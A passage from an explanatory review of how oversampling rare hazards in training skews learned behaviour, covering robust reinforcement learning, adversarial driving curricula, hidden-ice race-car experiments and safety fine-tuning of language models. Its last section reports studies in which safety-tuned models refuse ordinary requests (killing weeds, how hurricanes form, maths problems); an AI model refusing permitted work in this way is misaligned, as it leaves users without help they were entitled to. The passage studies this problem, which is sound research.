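Advis had the best worst-case reward of the six methods tested on all three robots. On two of them, its ordinary reward was substantially lower than SA-Reg's, by 27% on the hopper and 25% on Walker2d. Keeping ordinary experience at its true frequency therefore doesn't prevent a loss of ordinary performance if the objective itself includes robustness. The comparison doesn't include an agent trained without any robustness method, so it can't show the full loss.

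Andam and colleagues also found that the attackers that did the most damage to one agent were often ineffective against another. A test with only a few attackers can therefore make an agent look more robust than it is. This is a concern for RARL and its successors, whose tests often rely on training a new adversary against each finished policy. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) still uses this test, along with tests that change mass and friction.

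The ranking can also depend on how much weight the designer gives to the worst attacks. On Walker2d, Advis beat SA-Reg on average against the most damaging 2% of attackers, but SA-Reg did better when the average included a larger share of attackers.

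## Driving policies trained on staged collisions

For a self-driving car, many of the worst disturbances come from other road users. Closed-loop adversarial training takes a recording of real traffic, changes another vehicle's path so that it threatens the learner's car, and trains the learner on the result. As the learner improves, the method creates new threats that target its current weaknesses. This applies the previous section's zero-sum training to traffic and, like RARL, does not correct for oversampling hazards.

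Recordings contain few such threats. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, point out that safety-critical events are hard to learn from because they are rare and spread over an enormous number of possible traffic situations.

### How CAT stages a collision

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, introduced a version fast enough to stage new collisions throughout training. It works as follows:

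1. CAT picks a recorded scene at random and keeps its first second.
2. A traffic-forecasting model proposes several paths that one other vehicle might take next, each with a probability.
3. CAT compares each path with the learner's latest drives through the same scene and checks for collisions. Earlier collisions score higher, because the forecast becomes less reliable with time.
4. It multiplies each path's probability by its collision score, averaged over those drives, and selects the path with the highest product.
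5. The simulator replays the scene with the selected path, and the learner trains on it.

Suppose the model gives a 90% chance that the other car stays in its lane, an 8% chance that it cuts in, and a 2% chance that it swerves violently. If staying in lane never causes a collision, cutting in causes one in half of the learner's recent drives, and swerving always does, then multiplying each path's probability by its collision rate gives 0, 0.04 and 0.02, so CAT selects the cut-in. Including the path's probability steers CAT away from the most violent manoeuvre when a more plausible one is also dangerous.

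In the published algorithm, every training episode uses a path selected this way. So the cut-in would happen every time CAT chose it for the scene, although the model gives it only an 8% probability. Zhang and his co-authors call their technique "resampling", but no step in it restores the original frequencies.

A designer could use the products in step 4 to correct for oversampling. These products are proportional to the probability of each path given a collision, the kind of distribution that Carey's learner tries to estimate. The designer could draw paths from this distribution, mix in ordinary ones, and weight each by its likelihood ratio. But CAT always takes the highest-scoring path, so the others never appear in training and can't be reweighted.

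The learner's reward is its progress toward the destination minus a penalty for a collision. Zhang and colleagues used 500 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. They report that CAT made driving safer on scenes kept out of training, in both recorded and staged traffic.

### How AlignADV changes the training

A path chosen because it is likely to cause a collision may leave the learner no way to escape. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, give the example of a car in the next lane that drives straight into the learner's side. Their method, AlignADV, changes both the paths the forecasting model produces and the scenes the learner practises on.

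A staged scene counts as solvable if a rule-based expert driver, which knows where every other vehicle will go, avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of its route. Direct preference optimisation, a technique that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, then adjusts the forecasting model to favour paths that produce solvable scenes.

This reduced the number of unsolvable paths from 606 to 20, apparently out of 15,360 (32 for each of 480 scenes). The remaining paths were still dangerous. The average minimum time to collision, which measures how close two vehicles are to hitting each other, stayed at about 0.58 seconds.

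The original 606 were 4% of the paths, but unsolvable scenes probably made up a larger share of training, because CAT's selection rule favours paths that cause collisions. If the total is 15,360, at most 20 of the 480 scenes could still have had an unsolvable path after the adjustment.

AlignADV also trains a neural network to predict whether the current policy will get through each scene. One of the network's inputs is the policy's actions in 149 standard situations, a "behavioral fingerprint" with much the same purpose as the one in FPO. AlignADV chooses each scene with probability proportional to 1 minus its predicted chance of success, so a scene with a 20% chance comes up eight times as often as one with a 90% chance. This makes the filter more important, because without it, unsolvable scenes would have the lowest predictions and come up most often.

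The share of episodes with a newly staged threat follows a fixed schedule. With the published settings, its value after t of the 1 million training steps is

min(0.9, 1.8 × t/1,000,000)

This share is zero at the start, 45% after a quarter of training, and 90% from the halfway point onward. Some of the remaining 10% of episodes are also staged, because AlignADV keeps up to five earlier staged versions of each scene alongside the original. If every scene had five staged versions and AlignADV chose evenly among all six, one in six of these remaining episodes would be unaltered, or 1.7% of the total. The preference for difficult scenes would probably lower this further.

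### Crashes and route completion

Mei and colleagues trained policies on 382 scenes and tested them on 98 others, each nine seconds long. The normal tests used recorded traffic, and the adversarial tests added a threatening vehicle. In the table, "replay" means training on recorded traffic alone. The methods in the last four rows all use the solvable paths but differ in how they choose scenes.

| Training | Crashes, normal | Route completed, normal | Crashes, adversarial | Route completed, adversarial |
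|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 18.65% | 73.69% | 40.31% | 65.77% |
| CAT | 15.95% | 75.73% | 35.77% | 67.68% |
| Solvable paths, random choice | 14.79% | 77.84% | 33.27% | 70.10% |
| Solvable paths, preset difficulty | 14.70% | 74.47% | 35.50% | 66.21% |
| Solvable paths, past results | 14.85% | 77.13% | 34.97% | 69.22% |
| Full AlignADV | 11.80% | 79.30% | 31.37% | 71.66% |

The full method did better than replay on all four measures. A policy's crash rate and route completion over a mixture of the two kinds of traffic are weighted averages of its results in each, so AlignADV would crash less and complete more of the route than replay whatever the true frequency of threats. A designer choosing between these two policies therefore doesn't need to know p. A corrected version of AlignADV might have done better still in normal traffic, but the study didn't include one.

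AlignADV also learned faster. Its crash rate in normal traffic fell below 16% after about 564,000 steps, compared with 950,000 for CAT, while replay never reached that level. The filter alone made less difference to safety. Replacing CAT with a random choice among solvable paths lowered the crash rate in normal traffic by 1.2 points, which is less than the variation between runs.

Crash rates don't measure excess caution, since a car that never moved would cause very few crashes. The study doesn't report speed or unnecessary braking, so route completion is the best evidence available. It should reflect some slow driving, because a slow car covers less of its route in nine seconds. CAT's completion rate was about 2 points higher than replay's in both kinds of traffic. This counts against Mei and her co-authors' claim that unfiltered staged collisions produce an overly conservative driver.

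But route completion also rises when a car crashes less, because a crash can end a drive early. In normal traffic, AlignADV had 6.9 fewer crashes per 100 drives than replay, and its completion rate was 5.6 points higher. If each crash cut off about four-fifths of a route, the avoided crashes would account for the entire gain. The car could even have become slower on its other drives, if the avoided crashes made up for the lost completion.

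Two comparisons within the table are more informative. Replacing CAT's paths with solvable ones raised normal completion by 2.1 points but reduced crashes by only 1.2 points. Even if every avoided crash restored a whole route, that would explain little more than half of the gain, so the solvable paths may also have made the car less hesitant or kept it on the road more often. But the difference is small enough to be chance.

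The other comparison tests choosing scenes by preset measures of complexity and risk. In normal traffic, this gave almost the same crash rate as random choice but a completion rate 3.4 points lower, a pattern that excess caution would produce. The study's separate measure of average cost was also higher (0.468 against 0.432). If this cost includes leaving the road, poor steering could explain the result instead.

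All the policies were also still poor drivers. A crash rate of 11.8% in nine-second scenes means about one crash every 76 seconds of driving. For drivers this poor, learning to brake and steer better can both reduce crashes and increase progress. A tradeoff between avoiding crashes and making progress would be easier to see in a policy that already drove competently.

### Three causes of excess caution

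A driving policy could be too cautious because hazards are too frequent in training, because some training scenes are ones no driver could survive, or because the reward gives too little weight to progress, and each of these causes needs a different remedy.

If another car makes a dangerous cut-in in 1 of every 1,000 real scenes, but training stages one in 90% of episodes, then by the odds-ratio formula, uncorrected training has the same effect as multiplying the payoffs in cut-in scenes by about 9,000. The staged and recorded versions of a scene share the same first second, so the cut-in is a hidden hazard until the other car begins to swerve. Until then, the learner has to choose a speed and following distance that suit whichever version it expects.

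Reweighting corrects this directly. The learner would still spend most of its practice on cut-ins, but it would choose its speed and distance as if cut-ins happened once in 1,000 scenes.

Researchers who test self-driving cars already use importance sampling in this way. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) report in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* that earlier methods of this kind worked only for short, simple manoeuvres involving very few vehicles, such as a cut-in lasting a few seconds. AlignADV's scenes are also short, and it changes the path of only one vehicle in each. A single weight per scene could therefore be enough, which would avoid the long products of ratios that cause trouble in OFFER. Finding the true frequency of each dangerous manoeuvre is harder. A forecasting model trained on recorded traffic will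 have seen few examples of these manoeuvres, so the probabilities that matter most for the correction are likely to be its least reliable.

Scenes where a crash is unavoidable, by contrast, don't change how policies rank, because every policy loses the same amount. Suppose that 5% of the first section's drives ended in an unavoidable crash with a penalty of 1,000. Driving fast would still beat driving slowly, by 0.94 instead of 0.99. But the crashes would add so much noise that measuring the value of driving fast to within a third of that gap would take about 500,000 drives instead of 9,400.

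Mei and colleagues argue that this lack of a useful signal pushes the learner into conservative driving, but noise alone needn't favour caution. A more direct cause is a scene where the car can avoid a crash only by abandoning its route, for example by never pulling out at a junction. Waiting is the right choice in that scene, but a learner trained on many such scenes may start to wait at every junction. AlignADV's filter is well suited to this problem because the expert must complete 85% of its route and avoid a crash.

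Filtering doesn't correct the frequency of the scenes that remain. AlignADV made nearly all its proposed paths solvable, but it still staged a new threat in 90% of episodes during the second half of training. Staying far back from other cars makes sense when almost every training drive includes a cut-in, even if the policy could escape each one by braking. Reweighting would reduce the influence of unsolvable scenes whose true frequency was known, but the learner would still waste training time on them.

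The filter can also wrongly keep or reject scenes, because it relies on an expert that has information about the future. The expert may escape by braking before the other car has shown any sign of turning. A learner without that information could survive the same scene only by driving slowly in every scene that looked like it, so the filter would keep a scene that teaches excess caution. The filter would also reject a scene in which the right decision was to wait for most of the nine seconds, and removing too many of these could teach the learner not to wait long enough.

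Neither remedy helps if the reward is wrong. CAT subtracts a collision penalty from the car's progress, and if that penalty is too large, the car will drive too cautiously even when every scene is solvable and every hazard has its true frequency. As with the driver on the icy road, a designer can't tell from a slow policy alone whether the penalty or the hazard's frequency is to blame. The designer could find out by training again with the same reward and weights that restore the true frequency. If the car learned to handle threats well but still drove too slowly in ordinary traffic, the reward would be the more likely cause.

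### The evidence on normal driving

Mei and her co-authors claim that unsolvable scenes severely reduce route completion and efficiency in normal traffic. In support, they cite a 2026 *Nature Communications* paper by Feng and others on breaking through "safety performance stagnation" in autonomous vehicles. University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026) describes what appears to be the same study. It reports that training on both crashes and near misses worked better than training on crashes alone, and that the vehicle's safety performance improved by 90% at Mcity, the university's test facility.

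Henry Liu, who directs Mcity, describes a "seesaw problem" in which a car is trained to fix one weakness and another appears. This gives some support to the worry that concentrating on failures can harm other parts of a car's driving. But the evidence in the university's account covers only safety. The account has no figures for speed, braking or route completion and no comparison of solvable and unsolvable scenes, so it doesn't establish that unsolvable scenes make normal driving worse.

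The finding about near misses is still relevant to caution. In a near miss, the car got through a dangerous situation without crashing, so the designer knows the scene is survivable without having an expert check it. A near miss also gives the learner an example of an action that worked, which a crash does not.

Including near misses also reduces the oversampling needed. Liu says they are a thousand times as common as crashes in simulated testing. Suppose crashes occur in one scene in a million and near misses in one in a thousand. To make dangerous scenes half of training using crashes alone, a designer would have to oversample them by a factor of 500,000. With near misses included, a factor of about 500 is enough. An uncorrected learner would still greatly overestimate how often hidden hazards occur, but the bias would be much smaller.

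### Choosing the mix by its results

AlignADV set its schedule in advance and didn't test others, so its results can't show whether 90% staged episodes is better than, say, 30%. *Lamarck's Driving School* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the training mix as something to optimise. It criticises methods such as CAT for choosing scenes by how dangerous they are instead of by how well the car drives afterwards, which may bias training toward the worst cases.

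The procedure starts with several candidate mixes based on statistics from recorded traffic. The mixes differ in features such as the initial traffic and the behaviour of other vehicles. A separate policy trains on each mix for the same number of steps, and its score is a weighted combination of driving measures. The procedure then combines and randomly alters the best mixes to produce the next candidates, and training on these starts from the policies already trained.

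This search reduced the loss in performance by up to 25.07% compared with the baseline. The most successful mixes shifted emphasis from one kind of challenge to another between stages, whereas AlignADV raises the share of staged threats until it levels off. Ye and colleagues turned these shifts into a simpler schedule that needs no further search and still reduced the loss by 19.13%.

Like FPO, the procedure can reject a mix that makes the car too cautious, provided the score rewards progress and the evaluation scenes contain hazards at a realistic rate. If the evaluation scenes are also unusually dangerous, the search will favour cautious policies for the same reason uncorrected training does. The procedure also scores each mix on its immediate results, so it may discard one whose benefits would appear only at a later stage.

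## A race car on hidden ice

The tests of CAT and AlignADV didn't include a version that corrected for the frequency of threats. Jiang and colleagues did compare corrected and uncorrected training, using a simulated race car on tracks with patches of ice the car can't see. Their corrected method, SAMPLR, resamples the outcome of each learning step from the true distribution, so it needs no likelihood ratios.

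### A curriculum that follows regret

The comparison starts from an uncorrected curriculum called Robust Prioritized Level Replay (PLR⊥). It stores the training situations where the policy has the highest regret, which is the gap between the best possible return and the return the policy gets. In the race-car task, half of the episodes train the agent on stored situations. The other half only score new, randomly generated situations, and the agent doesn't learn from them. A crash that no policy could avoid involves no regret, so PLR⊥ passes over the kind of unsolvable scene that AlignADV had to filter out. The best possible return is unknown, so PLR⊥ estimates regret from errors in the agent's value function.

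Choosing situations this way changes how often each one occurs in training, which Jiang and his co-authors call curriculum-induced covariate shift. As with any oversampling, the shift can change the best policy only when the hazard is hidden. Their published proof assumes that if only one situation could have produced what the agent has seen, that situation was certain to produce it. Jiang corrects this in his doctoral thesis, *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), where any probability above zero is enough.

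### Choosing between an apple and a banana

In the first experiment, an agent must get through up to eight rooms, kicking down locked doors, and eat one of two fruits in the last room. Only one fruit is correct in each episode, and the agent can't find out which. The apple is correct 70% of the time and earns 3, while the banana is correct 30% of the time and earns 10. The wrong fruit earns nothing. The banana is the better choice because always eating it earns 3 on average (0.3 × 10), while always eating the apple earns 2.1 (0.7 × 3).

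The apple becomes the better choice once it is correct in more than 10/13 of episodes, or about 77%, so a small shift from 70% can reverse the decision. A curriculum that follows regret tends to produce such a shift. An agent that always eats the banana has a regret of 3 when the apple is correct and none when the banana is, so the curriculum presents more apple episodes. When their share passes 77%, the agent does better to eat the apple. Its regret is then 10 whenever the banana is correct, so the curriculum goes back to presenting more banana episodes. Jiang and colleagues observed large swings like this, and the agent never settled on the banana.

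Even if the swings stopped, the agent would learn the wrong policy. It would settle on eating the apple in 3 out of 13 episodes, because only that mixture makes the regret the same for both fruits. At the true frequencies, this mixture earns about 2.79 instead of 3. The mixture doesn't depend on those frequencies, so the agent would settle on it even if the apple were correct only 10% of the time.

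PLR⊥ had the lowest return after 200 million training steps, averaged over ten runs. Sampling everything at its true frequency did little better, with a return of about 1, because the agent struggled to get through the rooms. The best method, which the researchers call naive grounding, let the curriculum choose the rooms but drew the correct fruit at its true frequency. Agents trained this way learned to eat the banana whenever they reached the last room. In further tests where the apple was correct 50% or 30% of the time, the uncorrected curriculum did less harm because only a larger shift in that frequency would reverse the best choice.

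### How SAMPLR resamples the ice

Naive grounding loses nothing in the fruit task, because the correct fruit affects only the final reward. Ice also affects where the car goes next, and the agent needs practice at recovering from skids, which it would rarely get if ice appeared at its true frequency during training.

Each track in the race-car task has its own ice rate, which is the chance that any given tile is icy. The true distribution of ice rates is Beta(1, 15), which averages 6.25%, with most tracks having rates close to zero. Icy tiles have no friction, so the car can't brake or accelerate on them. The car gets a reward for each new tile it reaches and a small penalty for every step.

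SAMPLR lets the curriculum choose icy tracks but takes its learning updates from a second simulator:

1. The curriculum picks a track from its store, and the car drives on it in the main simulator.
2. Before each step, the second simulator copies the car's exact physical state.
3. The second simulator calculates how likely each ice rate is, given the tiles that the car has already crossed, and redraws the ice on all the other tiles to match.
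4. The car chooses an action, and the second simulator works out the reward and the next state.
5. The learning update uses this resampled result, as does the track's regret score. The main simulator carries on with the original track.

The calculation in step 3 is simple for this distribution. After a icy tiles and b dry ones, the expected ice rate is

(1 + a) / (16 + a + b)

Suppose the curriculum picks a track with 60% ice. At the start, the second simulator puts ice on an average of 6.25% of the tiles ahead. If six of the first ten tiles are icy, this average rises to 7/26, or 27%. If 60 of the first 100 are icy, it rises to 61/116, or 53%. The updates therefore don't teach the car to expect ice at the start of a drive. They include a lot of ice only after the car has crossed a lot of it, when a deployed car should also expect more.

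The second simulator draws each outcome from the right distribution, so every update counts equally and the long products of ratios that caused trouble for OFFER never arise. But resampling loses one benefit of oversampling. The driver from the first section has no information about ice before choosing a speed, so the second simulator would put ice on 1 drive in 1,000, the same as training at the true frequency. Importance sampling with q = 0.1 would give the driver a hundred times as many icy outcomes to learn from. SAMPLR provides extra practice once a hazard has begun, as when the car is already skidding, but no extra examples of ice that comes without warning. For the same reason, SAMPLR is identical to naive grounding in the fruit task.

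The idea comes from off-belief learning, a method for cooperative games. Each agent learns as if its partners' past moves had followed a fixed rule, which stops agents from developing private codes that new partners can't understand. In SAMPLR, the curriculum takes the partner's role, and the car learns as if the curriculum had placed ice at its true frequency.

SAMPLR needs a simulator that it can reset to any state, the true distribution of ice, and a way to update that distribution based on what has happened so far. Jiang and his co-authors used an exact formula for the update and a perfect copy of the simulator, so their results don't show how well learned approximations would work. They suggest that a designer could estimate the true distribution from samples, but warn that any bias in the estimate can carry over to the policy. SAMPLR also increased training time from about 24 hours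 to 42.

A policy that is optimal for SAMPLR's objective is provably also optimal at the true frequencies, for every history that can occur in training. The proof assumes that the agent can choose its action separately for each history. If it can, making some histories more common doesn't change the best action after any of them. But the race car's network has no memory and receives one image at a time, showing the nearby track and a dashboard with the car's latest action and return. It can't easily distinguish a track where the car has crossed 60 icy tiles from one where the car has crossed none, so it has to drive similarly on both. When the curriculum favours icy tracks, the resampled tiles will be icy more than 6.25% of the time on average, so some bias towards caution could remain.

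### Returns on icy tracks

The researchers trained each method for 5 million steps and tested it on simulated Formula 1 tracks, which were longer and more complex than the training tracks. The table gives the average return over ten runs, with its standard error.

| Ice rate in the test | True-frequency sampling | Uncorrected curriculum (PLR⊥) | True-frequency ice within a curriculum | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
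| True distribution | 581 ± 23 | 543 ± 21 | 618 ± 6 | 616 ± 6 |
| 20% | 332 ± 63 | 323 ± 60 | 363 ± 15 | 393 ± 13 |
| 40% | 94.7 ± 41 | 43 ± 38 | 75 ± 39 | 195 ± 11 |
| 60% | −76.3 ± 24 | −115 ± 12 | −79 ± 25 | −1 ± 17 |
| 80% | −131.1 ± 11 | −151 ± 6 | −139 ± 9 | −111 ± 7 |

Under the true distribution, both corrected curricula beat the uncorrected one by about 75 points, more than three times the standard error of the difference. Their lead over true-frequency sampling is less certain, at about one and a half standard errors. SAMPLR shows no sign of excess caution compared with naive grounding, since driving too slowly would have lowered its return under the true distribution and the two methods scored almost the same.

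SAMPLR's advantage over naive grounding is largest on very rare tracks. Under the true distribution, about 1 track in 2,100 has an ice rate above 40%, and about 1 in 930,000 has a rate above 60%. Gaining 120 points on 1 track in 2,100 adds less than 0.1 to the average return, so a designer who cares only about that average has no reason to choose SAMPLR over the simpler method. SAMPLR is more useful to a designer who wants the car to cope with severe ice whenever it appears, or who suspects that ice is more common than recorded.

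Jiang and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for SAMPLR's improvement at ice rates of 40% and 60%, and below 0.05 at 80%. If each run counts as one result, the standard errors in the table suggest weaker evidence. A standard test comparing SAMPLR with true-frequency sampling would then give p-values of about 0.04 at 40% ice, 0.02 at 60% and 0.14 at 80%. Still, SAMPLR had the highest average at all four fixed rates, with half as many learning updates as true-frequency sampling.

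### Too little ice in the uncorrected curriculum

Jiang and his co-authors introduced the problem with the example of a curriculum that oversamples icy roads and makes a driver too cautious. In their experiment, however, the uncorrected curriculum exposed the car to less ice than true-frequency sampling did, while SAMPLR exposed it to more. The researchers suggest that regret was higher on dry tracks because these are easier to drive and offer higher returns. The scoring rule may have added to the effect, because it counts only the moments when the car does better than its value function predicted, and unexpected ice usually makes a car do worse.

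An uncorrected curriculum can therefore leave an agent with too little caution. The uncorrected car had the lowest average return in every row of the table. This is consistent with too little practice on ice, although the study didn't measure caution directly. None of the four methods trained a car on too much ice without correction, so this comparison can't show how much an overcautious car would have lost.

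If regret were computed exactly, the curriculum's choice would depend on how the agent currently behaves. In the first section's icy-road example, a driver that always goes slowly has a regret of 2 on dry roads and none on icy ones, so the curriculum would present only dry roads, while a driver that always goes fast has a regret of 1,008 on ice, so the curriculum would present only ice. The curriculum and the driver balance when ice appears on 1 drive in 505, the frequency at which both speeds are equally good. At that point the driver would go fast on only 1 drive in 505, however common ice really was. This policy is far too cautious if the true frequency of ice is 1 in 1,000, but close to the best one if it is 3 in 1,000.

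Other scoring rules could change the direction of the error again. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects situations by "learnability", favouring those the agent solves sometimes but not reliably. A car that had mastered dry roads would then get more icy ones, and without a correction it could become too cautious.

Constantly changing the training mix may itself cause problems. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) examines whether methods that stabilise learning help agents keep adapting as a curriculum shifts. The swings in the fruit task are an extreme case because each one reversed the best choice.

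### Partial corrections and broken warnings

A curriculum can also use likelihood ratios. *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (2022) sorts driving scenes into groups by difficulty, samples some groups more often depending on how the agent is performing, and weights the results to compensate. It also tests partial corrections, which raise each weight w to a power β between 0 (no correction) and 1 (full correction). The paper reports that such a curriculum can match or beat fixed sampling schemes without hand-tuned weights.

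A partial correction may not change a decision. At q = 0.1, the icy-road driver's training multiplies the odds of ice by 111. With β = 0.5, the remaining factor is the square root of 111, or about 10.5, and the driver still goes slowly on every drive. It goes fast, as it should, only when β is above about 0.85.

Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causally Aligned Curriculum Learning*, found a related way for a curriculum to make an agent too cautious. In their version of Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, a hidden variable determines at each step whether pushing the box to its goal earns 10 or loses 10. The box is yellow when the push would earn 10 and blue when it would lose 10. Losses occur three-quarters of the time, but an agent that watches the colour can avoid them all.

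The curriculum could set the colour directly, and this broke its link to the reward. If the curriculum paints every box yellow, pushing a yellow box is worth

0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × (−10) = −5

and the agent learns never to push. The true frequency of losses hasn't changed, but a hazard that the agent could observe has become hidden. The same could happen to a designer who tried to create more icy scenes by painting frost onto simulated roads without making them slippery. Frost would no longer indicate ice, and the car would learn to give it less weight as a warning.

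Li and colleagues tested four curriculum methods, including an earlier version of PLR⊥, with five random starts each. In Sokoban, 66% to 69% of the training tasks these methods generated had this kind of fault, and the agents failed to learn the right behaviour. The researchers then used a causal diagram to decide what a curriculum could safely change. A variable passes their test if changing how it is set has no further bearing on later rewards once the agent's observations and action are known. The starting positions of the agent and the box pass, but the colour does not. With the faulty tasks removed, agents trained with each of the four methods succeeded and outperformed an agent trained directly on the full game.

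Like naive grounding, this remedy takes the troublesome variable out of the curriculum's control. The designer doesn't need to know the hazard's true frequency, but does need to know which variables influence which others. A mistake in the diagram of these influences could let faulty tasks back in.

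## Language models trained on harmful requests

A language model that has only learned to follow instructions will often follow harmful ones too. Developers respond with safety fine-tuning, which trains the model on a mix of ordinary requests paired with helpful answers and harmful requests paired with refusals. Harmful requests are probably far more common in these mixes than in ordinary use. Safety fine-tuning therefore resembles uncorrected training in which harmful requests are the hazard, and a model that refuses safe requests resembles an overcautious driver.

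The researchers who study these mixes don't describe them as oversampled hazards, so the comparison is an interpretation of their results. It is loose because none of them reports how common harmful requests really are, which leaves p unknown, and because most of this training is imitation. The model learns to reproduce a target response, and the objective doesn't include the damage a bad answer would do. Extra examples of harmful requests can make up for that omission, as in Elkan's work on classification.

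### More safety data, more refusals

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, mixed 20,000 ordinary instructions with between 100 and 2,000 harmful ones, so the harmful share ranged from 0.5% to 9%. Their LLaMA model trained without safety data gave unsafe responses to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions they checked by hand. Adding 100 safety examples made responses less harmful, and adding 500 to 1,000 made them much less harmful. Scores on standard benchmarks didn't fall.

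But the model began to refuse safe prompts that look like unsafe ones, such as a question about killing weeds. Bianchi and colleagues tested this with 50 prompts from XSTest, a benchmark for excessive refusal. When trained with 2,000 safety examples, the model responded overcautiously to more than half of the prompts, although it still answered general instructions.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu et al., 2026) repeated the recipe on newer models with 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful ones. The two larger models responded safely to over 90% of harmful prompts, but the models also refused more than 20% of safe prompts that resembled harmful ones. During the early and middle stages of its training, the smallest model had about a 10% probability of refusing even a request to describe how a hurricane forms.

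### What frequency can explain

A clearly harmful request is an observed hazard, so the right response is the same however common such requests are. The same goes for a clearly safe one. Frequency matters when a request is ambiguous, because the hazard is then hidden in the user's intentions. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a request is harmful are

[P(words | harmful) / P(words | safe)] × (overall odds of a harmful request)

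The largest mix that Bianchi and colleagues used had 1 harmful request for every 10 harmless ones. If 1 real request in 1,000 is harmful, training multiplied the odds of harm by about 100. Suppose that 1 malicious person for every 50 innocent ones asks how to open a locked filing cabinet. Training turns those odds into 2 to 1, so a model that gives the more likely response will refuse. In effect, it refuses whenever the real chance of harm exceeds about 1%, which might be a sensible threshold for some requests and far too strict for others.

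Oversampling can't explain why a model would refuse to say how to blow up a balloon. If one such request in a million were harmful, multiplying the odds by 100 would raise the chance of harm to only 1 in 10,000. The model's error must be in the first factor in the formula, which measures how strongly the wording indicates harm.

A language model can easily learn to associate alarming words with refusal if the safe requests in its training data rarely use them. Suppose a word appears in 1 in 1,000 safe requests. A sample of 1,024 safe requests has a 36% chance of not including it, and the word then appears only in requests that the model should refuse.

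### The number of refusals and their wording

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) added between 256 and 2,048 harmful examples to a fixed set of 1,024 ordinary ones. They also varied the target response to the harmful requests, which was a stock refusal such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", an explanation of the danger, or both. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B refused safe requests that resembled harmful ones after this training. Kim and Kim counted an answer with a disclaimer as a refusal, so the rates are higher than they would be under a test that accepted such answers.

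| Harmful examples | Share of the mix | Stock refusal only | Both | Explanation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 20% | 54% | 60% | 35% |
| 512 | 33% | 68% | 63% | 29% |
| 1,024 | 50% | 75% | 64% | 33% |
| 2,048 | 67% | 82% | 66% | 34% |

In one model, the number of training examples strongly affected false refusals when every response was a stock refusal, but had almost no effect when every response was an explanation. In the other three models, training on eight times as many explanations raised false refusals by 9 to 15 percentage points. But in all four models, training on 2,048 explanations led to fewer false refusals than training on 256 examples that contained a stock refusal. A model that had only learned to overestimate the frequency of harm wouldn't be so sensitive to the wording of its training examples.

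The experiment doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of frequency, because the larger mixes also gave the model more total training. The extra examples improved safety only slightly, since Llama already complied with 6% or less of the harmful requests on each benchmark after training on 256 examples.

Fixed openings seem to contribute to false refusals. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every explanation in the safety data, false refusals rose from 35% to 55%, even though the phrase has nothing to do with danger. Replacing the single style of stock refusal with 15 varied ones, still followed by explanations, reduced false refusals from 60% to 45%.

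Another experiment tested individual words by training five versions of the model on the same 256 harmful requests, with explanations as the target responses. For each version, requests containing one chosen word (drug, kill, money, steal or shoot) also received a stock refusal. Each model then answered 50 safe prompts for each word. Compliance with prompts containing the chosen word fell by 6 to 24 points.

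The largest drop, for "money", is misleading because compliance with money prompts fell by 18 points even in the versions that targeted other words. For the remaining four words, compliance fell by an average of 11 points, or five or six prompts out of 50. Harmful requests were equally common in every version, so their frequency can't explain this modest effect; the model had learned to connect particular words with refusal.

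### Safe look-alikes and likelihood ratios

Weighting examples by likelihood ratios would correct the second factor in Bayes' formula, the overall odds of harm. In the largest mix from Bianchi and colleagues, if 1 in 1,000 requests were truly harmful, each harmful example would get a weight of about 0.011 and each ordinary one about 1.1. That should help with the filing cabinet example but would do little for the balloon one, because giving more weight to recipes or email summaries doesn't teach the model that blowing something up can be harmless.

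Adding safe requests that resemble harmful ones improves the model's estimate of the first factor by supplying examples that reweighting cannot create. It also changes the frequencies, and a designer can add too many. A model trained only on innocent questions about locked cabinets may become too willing to answer harmful ones.

None of these studies applies likelihood ratios based on a true frequency. The closest test is in Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, which uses the training loss

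α × (loss on harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on safe requests)

An AI model rewrote each harmful training request to remove the harm and keep the rest. For example, instructions for breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became instructions for retrieving documents legally and securely. Before safety fine-tuning, an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 refused 4% of these cleaned-up requests. It refused all of them after training with α = 1, which ignores safe data, and 71% after training with α = 0.2.

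Reducing the weight on harmful requests therefore left most of the false refusals in place. But the change from α = 1 to α = 0.2 also added safe data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weight. The weight of 0.2 also isn't based on an estimate of p, and a full correction might do better.

Xue and colleagues then replaced about 22,000 ordinary safe examples with 248 built from the cleaned-up requests. The table gives the results for the same Llama model.

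| Test | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary safe data | Matched safe data |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests refused (Koala) | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| Safe look-alikes refused (OR-Bench, hard set) | 17% | 99.9% | 59% |
| School maths problems refused (GSM8K) | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 86% | 1% | 8% |

The matched safe examples did far better, even though there were only 248 of them. Frequency can't explain this if α was the same in both cases. With so few safe examples, harmful requests made up a larger share of the data, which should have produced more refusals. If the training code averaged the loss over each set instead of summing it, the effective share was the same and frequency should have made no difference.

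The size of the advantage is less certain. A model that refuses 96% of school maths problems has learned very badly, while the models Bianchi and colleagues trained on similar ordinary data still answered general instructions. Xue and colleagues write that their method brought refusals below the starting level, but their figures for this model show higher refusal rates on all five benchmarks of safe requests.

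A comparison among matched examples gives better evidence that resemblance matters. When the researchers rewrote the safe examples so that each could omit one detail of the original request, refusals on Koala rose from 21% to 55%. The share of harmful requests answered on SORRY-Bench fell from 8% to 3%, so the closer match also led the model to answer more harmful requests. This increase was larger with reinforcement learning, where matched data cut refusals on one set of safe requests from 67% to 18% but raised the share of SORRY-Bench requests answered from 8% to 25%.

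### Teaching the difference first

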